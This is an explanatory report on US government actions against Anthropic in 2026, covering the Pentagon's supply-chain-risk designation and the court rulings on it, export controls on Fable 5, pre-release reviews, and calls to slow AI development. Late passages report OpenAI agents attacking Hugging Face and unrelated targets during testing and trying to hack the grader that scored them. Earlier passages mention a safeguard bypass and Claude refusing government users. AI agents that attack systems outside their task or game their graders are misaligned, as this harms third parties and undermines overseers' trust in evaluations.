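| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside in August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September 2026 |

Both statutes require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 statute also requires the agency to warn the supplier and hear its answer first, unless an urgent security interest justifies acting sooner.

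Hegseth's post covered more than a designation can, because neither statute reaches business unrelated to government work. Suppose a company writes guidance software for missiles and also uses Claude to draft job advertisements. Hegseth's post covered both the software and the advertisements, but the Pentagon could use a designation only to keep Claude out of the software.

### Coercion and retaliation

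Officials may criticise a company harshly, but they may not use government power to punish its speech. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, pressed insurers to cut ties with it after a school shooting in 2018. It also alleged that she offered, in one meeting, to overlook unrelated violations by Lloyd's of London if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The court held unanimously that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment.

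An official may urge others to shun a group but may not threaten them with legal consequences to suppress what the group says. In *Vullo*, the Court considered the official's power over the people she addressed, how a reasonable person would have understood her words, and how the insurers reacted.

By those measures, Hegseth's January remark about models that won't fight wars was persuasion, or a customer stating his needs. His post of 27 February was coercion, because he controlled the contracts of the companies he addressed, he gave them an order, and they took it seriously. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

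But the New York regulator in *Vullo* had allegedly tried to weaken a group because of its advocacy. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded a contract clause and did not ask Anthropic to be quiet. Coercing a company into changing its contract does not in itself violate free speech. Lin cited *Vullo* for the narrower point that the government cannot avoid First Amendment limits by attacking a speaker's business relationships instead of its words.

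Anthropic's claim depended mainly on the test for retaliation. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in the response. If it succeeds, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could lawfully have done so.

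### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on the whole case on 27 August. She considered Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the designation under § 3252 together.

The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had explained its limits in public and the proper use of AI in war is a question of great public concern. An essay or public statement defending a refusal to sign a clause is speech, even if the refusal itself is only a business decision.

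The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

The main document on motive is a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March to justify the designation. He wrote that the risk grew in four steps: Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and then one of its leaders questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The third step is direct evidence that Anthropic's speech mattered. The other three concern terms of use and control, though Lin found little support for two of them. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic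 had no objection to the operation.

Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government stopped defending this part of the memo and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a loss of "trust", which officials had tied to the company's public criticism.

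Lin also saw contradictions in the government's conduct. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to defence, he had considered compelling it to supply Claude because the model was essential to defence. The day after the designation, Michael thought a deal was close. In April the White House was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws.

Some of her other evidence is weaker. She relied on the punishment coming one day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set the date two days before Amodei spoke. She also read a later government brief as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the clause, because officials still feared it might secretly alter its models. Yet on 24 February Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid punishment by accepting it. The brief is better evidence that the government's justification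 changed than of what Hegseth wanted in February.

The breadth of the measures is harder for the government to explain. A dispute about weapons is a reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but not for the Treasury to drop Claude or for a defence contractor to stop using it in unrelated work. This strongly suggests that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. Breadth alone does not show whether they were punishing the refusal or the publicity, so the complaint about the press in the memo is important evidence.

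Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or customer, weighing its practical needs against the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that this approach did not apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies go far beyond a customer's choice. She added that Anthropic would win even if it did apply. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

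Lin concluded that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". She also ruled that they had denied the company a fair chance to respond, that it was not the kind of "adversary" § 3252 describes, and that the designation was arbitrary. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her order does not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good argument for the Pentagon to choose another model, which Lin's order allows.

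### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under § 4713. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court considered the financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war.

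On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

Katsas began with the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models. Government users had met refusals more than once, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic could create this danger without a backdoor, by training the next version of Claude to refuse certain targeting tasks, and the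 Pentagon's tests might not reveal every refusal before a battle.

The two courts gave the same incidents different weight. Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or even negligence. Katsas treated good faith as irrelevant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government had abandoned its claim about control after installation.

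The case also depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the law concerns hostile conduct, since it is about sabotage and malicious additions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read the word neutrally, so building a restriction into a product can count as manipulating it. On that reading, a drone maker that openly programs its aircraft to avoid airports might also be a supply chain risk if the military needed to fly there. The Pentagon would still have to show that excluding the company was necessary and that it had no milder option.

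Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her objection is strongest for companies that depend on defence work, because losing all of it could ruin them.

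The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that prompt notice after the decision, with a fair opportunity to contest it, satisfied due process. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology".

That sentence does not fully address the theory Lin accepted. She had found retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's position on military AI, which is separate from support for regulation. But if the refusal alone explains the exclusion, as the majority held, the claim fails under either theory.

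### How both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different government actions under different laws. A law that covers "any person" can apply to an American company acting in good faith even if a law about "an adversary" does not. Congress also gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under § 4713, so Lin could not have set that designation aside.

The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin judged the designation together with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contained most of the hostile language and imposed the widest penalties. Possibly the posts were retaliation and the Pentagon would have made the narrower exclusion anyway. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute, and the judges disagreed about why he made them.

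As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The rest of the February ban remains blocked. MeriTalk reports that Lin's ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury, to stop using Anthropic's products.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).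 That was the latest reported step before December. If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order, but the parties agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After that ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported that Lin's permanent order was in place and that nothing further had happened in her case.

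### Michael's defence of the designation

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that a federal appeals court had confirmed it. He cited Anthropic's terms of service, which he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that relying on Claude put the supply chain at risk if the Pentagon's suppliers could not use it for such work. The partisan outlet Freedom Bunker (2026) quotes the interview.

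This account closely matches the D.C. Circuit's. Michael did not mention hostile press coverage, which he had included in his March memo, or support for AI legislation. But he was speaking after a court victory that rested on the contract terms, so he had good reason to emphasise them.

Michael's description of the terms is also broader than the dispute Lin described. By the end of the talks, Anthropic was insisting on only two limits, and neither would have barred all weapons development or all battlefield management. Michael may have had Anthropic's ordinary usage policy in mind. He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities, but according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

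### Was support for regulation a motive?

There is little sign that Anthropic's support for AI legislation caused the designations. The Pentagon awarded the company its large agreement in July 2025, a month after Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. It kept negotiating after Anthropic backed SB 53 and Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture. The government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had long advocated AI safety, but that officials acted only when the company refused to remove its limits.

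Officials' statements support the same conclusion. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned a bill or a state law in the posts that announced the ban. Michael's account of the growing risk is about contract terms, operations and the press. In their April order, the D.C. Circuit judges, including Henderson, had already named a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order.

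OpenAI is a partial comparison. It announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In June it too asked Congress for compulsory safety tests, and no designation followed. This suggests that a company could favour binding rules and remain a military supplier if it accepted the Pentagon's terms. A company that refused the same clause without publicity would be a better test, but Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised the same concerns.

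Some evidence suggests a wider dislike of Anthropic's outlook. Hegseth mocked its "effective altruism", a charitable movement in which many people warn about the dangers of AI, and attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology". In an internal memo of 27 February, Amodei told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured the company partly because it had supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. The memo is only evidence of what he believed about officials' motives. It became public after Hegseth had signed the designations, so it cannot have provoked them.

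In November, a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose when it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). The think tank does not speak for the Pentagon, and it wrote eight months after the designations.

Anthropic also claimed retaliation under the First Amendment right to petition the government, which covers requests for new laws. Lin did not rule on that claim because Anthropic had already won its claim over its public criticism of the Pentagon.

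## Why did the government restrict new AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to hold back new models. Officials were mainly worried that hackers or foreign spies would misuse the models. Bad relations with Anthropic may explain why officials treated the company so harshly, but there is little sign that they were reacting to its support for safety laws. Ten days before the first restriction, Trump had signed an order that ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

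### The executive order of 2 June

Frontier models had become good at finding flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair the flaws and those who exploit them. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), Trump told agencies to strengthen their defences and to form a clearinghouse with the industry for finding and patching vulnerabilities. He also gave security officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models.

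The review would cover only a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model", so a company would have to ask whether the order applied to its model. California's SB 53 instead uses the amount of computation used in training, so a company can work out for itself whether that law applies.

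A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The public might wait longer, because the partners would get the model first. If they had it to themselves for two weeks, the general release would come up to 44 days after the government first got access.

Trump had hesitated to go even this far. Early reports suggested that he would have an agency, possibly CAISI, vet all new models, but by late May the plan had softened to voluntary sharing, according to Gizmodo. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that the White House then abruptly postponed a draft nearly identical to the final order, after inviting AI executives to the signing. Trump said he worried the order would "get in the way" of American innovation, Gold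 reports. The version he signed states that nothing in the review section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

### From release to withdrawal in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It was a version of Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws, with safeguards meant to make it safe for the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A source told Axios that Anthropic had received explicit approval to deploy the model. This is the company's account, and the June order had not created a formal approval process.

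Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House as well. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned it on a call about something else and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who says the administration had asked for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models.

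On Friday morning Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that the officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Officials complained that he had been unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false".

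During three calls, Amodei argued that the reported method was narrow and much less dangerous than one that would disable the safeguards generally. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had proof. They urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily, but he refused. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026).

White House officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of requests. People close to Anthropic said the government had given no earlier warning and then set a 90-minute deadline. Both accounts can be true, because the two sides had been talking for only about four hours when Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

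At Trump's direction, Lutnick had called Amodei to tell him the letter was coming. After reading it, Amodei realised he would have to take the models offline and called back, and Lutnick told him that was the goal. A US official gave this account to Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### How an export control closed the home market

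The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to them, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department's export control bureau can impose such a requirement on one company through a confidential notice, known as an "is informed" letter, without first writing a general rule.

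Export law also covers transfers inside the United States. If an engineer in Seattle gives controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a temporary visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. Anthropic employs foreign nationals, so some of its staff lost access to the models.

Anthropic could not tell in real time which customers were American and which were foreign. A billing address in Ohio, for example, does not show whether the user is a citizen or a Brazilian student. The government could enforce the directive with criminal penalties, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the rule was about foreigners.

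Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). One of the rules he cited covers such users from a defined set of countries, yet he restricted access for all foreigners. A narrower restriction would have matched his stated reason and spared most customers, though a foreign spy could pose as a customer in another country. His remark to Amodei suggests he wanted Fable 5 off the market altogether until Anthropic had fixed it.

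It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. It also exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

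The department could reply that a foreign developer can copy a model's abilities by distillation, a danger Anthropic has often described. But if the chance of reconstructing source code does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a model's answers one. The government has a better case when it comes to employees who handle the weights, because they have the technology itself.

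The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, so Lutnick had no such listing to rely on a year later. In a letter to him on 18 June, lawmakers wrote that he appeared to be making "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Five days later, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive.

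### The talks and the release

On Saturday 13 June, Lutnick and Cairncross held calls with Anthropic's Tom Brown and its policy chief, Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where Brown could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and demanded more, the US official told Axios.

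Trump softened his position on Anthropic before his agencies did. Asked in an Axios interview published on 19 June whether Anthropic was a security threat, he said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." The controls stayed in place for another 11 days. The Commerce Department first allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to specific trusted partners. On 27 June, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5, although other agencies had found it safe, according to Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

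Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give the government access to new frontier models before release and to provide computing power for joint research. CAISI tested the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

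In his letter to Brown, Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. It was now hard for Anthropic to refuse the pre-release review, although Trump's order had made it voluntary.

### The request to OpenAI

While those talks continued, officials turned to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol. On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would begin with a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 government-approved organisations could use the models. According to TechSpot (2026), Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, and the government's request reportedly followed concerns in Cairncross's office and the White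 House science office.

In OpenAI's own tests, Sol had not exceeded the company's highest danger threshold for hacking. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

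CAISI evaluated the models while OpenAI's technical staff answered its questions in Washington, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI launched them publicly on 9 July. On 2 June, OpenAI had asked Congress to make CAISI testing compulsory, but with no power to block a release. By the end of the month, it had accepted a temporary block even though Congress had passed no law requiring one.

### The July access decisions and the secret standards

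The government soon extended its control over who could use the AI models most capable of hacking. Anthropic had chosen the partners for Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report of 17 July that both partner lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

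Trump's order had described choosing partners in collaboration with developers. A government veto differs from that and affects more companies than the two developers. A bank that officials left off the list would have to wait while its competitors used the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

Clear standards might have made such decisions more predictable. A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished the promised framework by the 1 August deadline, but they decided not to publish it. Trump's order classified the tests and the threshold for coverage but not the framework. An official argued in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House did not have to share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

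Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covered only models that were closed, had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed a national security risk. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. Excluding open models avoided a new burden on open-weight developers, whose interests Sacks has defended, but it left out the models that are hardest to withdraw after release.

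Companies at the early-August presentation could not scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The document also contained no process for telling the public about incidents that models caused before release. This omission mattered because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing a few weeks earlier.

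Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favoured large companies over smaller and open-source developers, because mainly large companies had seen the rules. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage, but his former colleagues created one by keeping the framework secret. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

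A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The administration continued to use voluntary arrangements afterwards. On 3 December it was still setting dates for companies to meet under a separate accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

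### Was it a security decision or political pressure?

The way the episode began suggests a real security concern. The warning came from a large investor in Anthropic, which stood to gain from the company's success. Bessent, who received the warning, had worked with Wiles to repair relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. Officials consulted the NSA before acting, and two technical agencies kept asking for changes after Trump said the company was no longer a threat. If officials had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, they could have restricted its older models too.

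The concern may still have been exaggerated. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could reproduce the results that had alarmed officials. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had seen the research, wrote that it contained "some valid findings" but showed no unique capabilities that would justify such a reaction.

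Sacks replied on X that it was hard to see how anyone could call a way of operating a cyber weapon "not 'serious'". His argument would be strong if the method had released abilities unique to Fable 5, but Stamos and Anthropic deny that it did. Anthropic also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence on 12 June, which made the claim difficult to answer in four hours.

OpenAI's treatment is the most useful comparison:

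| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Fable 5 was already public | Before public launch |
| Government action | Export licence requirement | Request for a limited preview |
| Company's response | Refused to withdraw Fable 5, then obeyed the directive | Agreed, but objected publicly |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody at first, then selected partners for Mythos 5 | About 20 approved organisations |
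| End of the restriction | 1 July, after 19 days | 9 July, after 13 days |

Officials held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI over similar fears, so hostility to Anthropic cannot explain the whole policy. They treated Anthropic more severely, but its model was already in public use and the company had refused a request. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic before agreeing.

The comparison is less useful for judging whether policy views mattered, because OpenAI had also asked for binding rules. A better test would be whether the government delayed an equally capable closed model from a company that opposed such rules. Jassy's call on 11 June explains the timing of the controls much better than Anthropic's legislative framework does, although Anthropic published the framework on 10 June, just two days before the controls.

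There is more evidence that officials distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that the Pentagon dispute had deepened animosity towards the company among Trump's technology advisers. Fortune reported a denial that the export controls were related to that dispute. Earlier distrust could still have made officials less willing to accept Amodei's assurances, or to give him a weekend to respond.

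In an interview with Axios at the start of September, Lutnick said that the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side" with Trump administration*). He could have meant that Anthropic had fixed a security problem, or that it had learned to defer to the president. That week, Brown publicly praised a post in which Trump had promoted data centres, which gives some support to the second interpretation.

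Anthropic was able to return to "the right side" while still asking for binding safety rules, so that request was probably not what had put it on the wrong side. Lutnick seems to have cared more about the company's cooperation with officials than about its opinions on legislation.

### The argument over discretion

The government can reach a justified decision through a bad procedure. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who objected that the government had no meaningful process, warned that arbitrary decisions would eventually bring the heavy regulation that the administration fears. She argued that such decisions make a catastrophe or an abuse of power more likely, after which the public demands strict rules. Brad Carson, who leads a political action committee that supports AI safety, described the government's approach to Gold as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

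Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he acknowledged that other agencies had not formally reviewed it but said the law did not require them to. Speed is the best argument for such discretion. If Fable 5 really had been a ready-made weapon for hackers, a procedure with public notice and hearings would have left it in use for weeks.

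But an emergency power can include a prompt review after the government acts. In his letters, Lutnick offered Anthropic no hearing before or after the shutdown, and its customers had no say. Officials would also have lost little time by giving the company written evidence on 12 June, since engineers needed to understand the problem to fix it.

Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own framework might have been too narrow for this case, because a warning from an investor like Amazon would not have counted as an independent evaluator's finding. A law meant to replace official discretion would need to let the government act on credible warnings from outsiders.

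Trump's ad hoc measures were less predictable than Biden's order, so the AI executives who had backed deregulation had some reason to complain about them to Politico. Under Biden's order, a developer could tell from its training computation whether it had to report to the government, and it could still sell its model after reporting. In June 2026, a developer could lose the ability to sell its newest model within an afternoon because of a rule it had never seen.

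## How did the White House answer calls to slow AI development?

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and Trump dismissed their fears. About two weeks later he signed a safety accord with six companies, including Anthropic. The accord provides for outside audits, but it creates no legal duties and sets no limit on the pace of development.

### What prompted the calls

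The intrusion into Hugging Face in July was the most important cause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacking targets unrelated to their assignment and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal judgement, and it assumes that models will keep improving faster than developers learn to control them.

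AI company employees had also published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei adopted. Then, days before Amodei's essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His resignation is good evidence that some people inside the companies are frightened, but it adds little to what outsiders know about the risk.

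### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published the essay on 12 September. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, he gave a second reason for slowing down: since roughly that summer, progress had sped up sharply because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

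- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, from METR for example. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
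- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The steps need not happen in strict order, but the second depends on something like the first, because a company has little reason to keep a promise to slow down if it cannot tell whether its competitors are keeping theirs.

Amodei thinks early calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense. The models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study such behaviour. He compares studying it in those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This explains why extra time is more useful now than in 2023, but not how much is enough, since next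 year's models will presumably be even more informative.

Altman agreed with the call to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, Outlook India reports. This was his only specific promise, and it concerned the first step, which a company can take without its competitors' agreement. Musk endorsed the essay more vaguely. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a version of the idea within hours.

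Some companies objected. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged the concerns but argued that developers would pace themselves safely without regulation. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that the rules could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

### Trump's first response

Trump called the fears about AI "a hoax". On 14 September he posted that his presidency was the only safety guardrail AI needed, and that slowing down would only help adversaries such as China, according to The Straits Times.

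Trump acted quickly against Anthropic's models in June, but his officials knew of the problem only because Amazon had chosen to tell them. No federal law required developers to report such problems, so a president who relies on his own judgement may not hear about the next one in time.

Trump has also argued that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). That is a reasonable answer to a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank, but a poor one to the Hugging Face intrusion, because nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets.

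Administration officials kept talking to Anthropic. On 15 September Tom Brown, the company's representative in Washington, discussed AI safety risks on a video call with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The Pentagon said afterwards that it kept in contact with frontier companies but its stance on Anthropic "has not changed". Michael had publicly rejected Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Lutnick was eager to counter negative messages about AI before the November elections.

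### Why an agreed slowdown raises antitrust questions

Antitrust law exists to keep companies competing. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell is one of the clearest examples. Suppose three developers each plan to release a stronger model in March. If one decides on its own to wait until September, its customers can go to the other two. If all three agree to wait, customers have to keep paying for older models, and no company needs to cut prices to keep them. This harms customers even if the companies sincerely fear their new models.

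A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

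Talking about safety is less risky. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped from a test environment, Google can protect its own systems and customers lose nothing. Several antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

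Amodei had written that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies can probably compare test methods without a waiver, but they might well need one to agree to limit the pace of development, which is part of his second step. By 7 October the request had apparently grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

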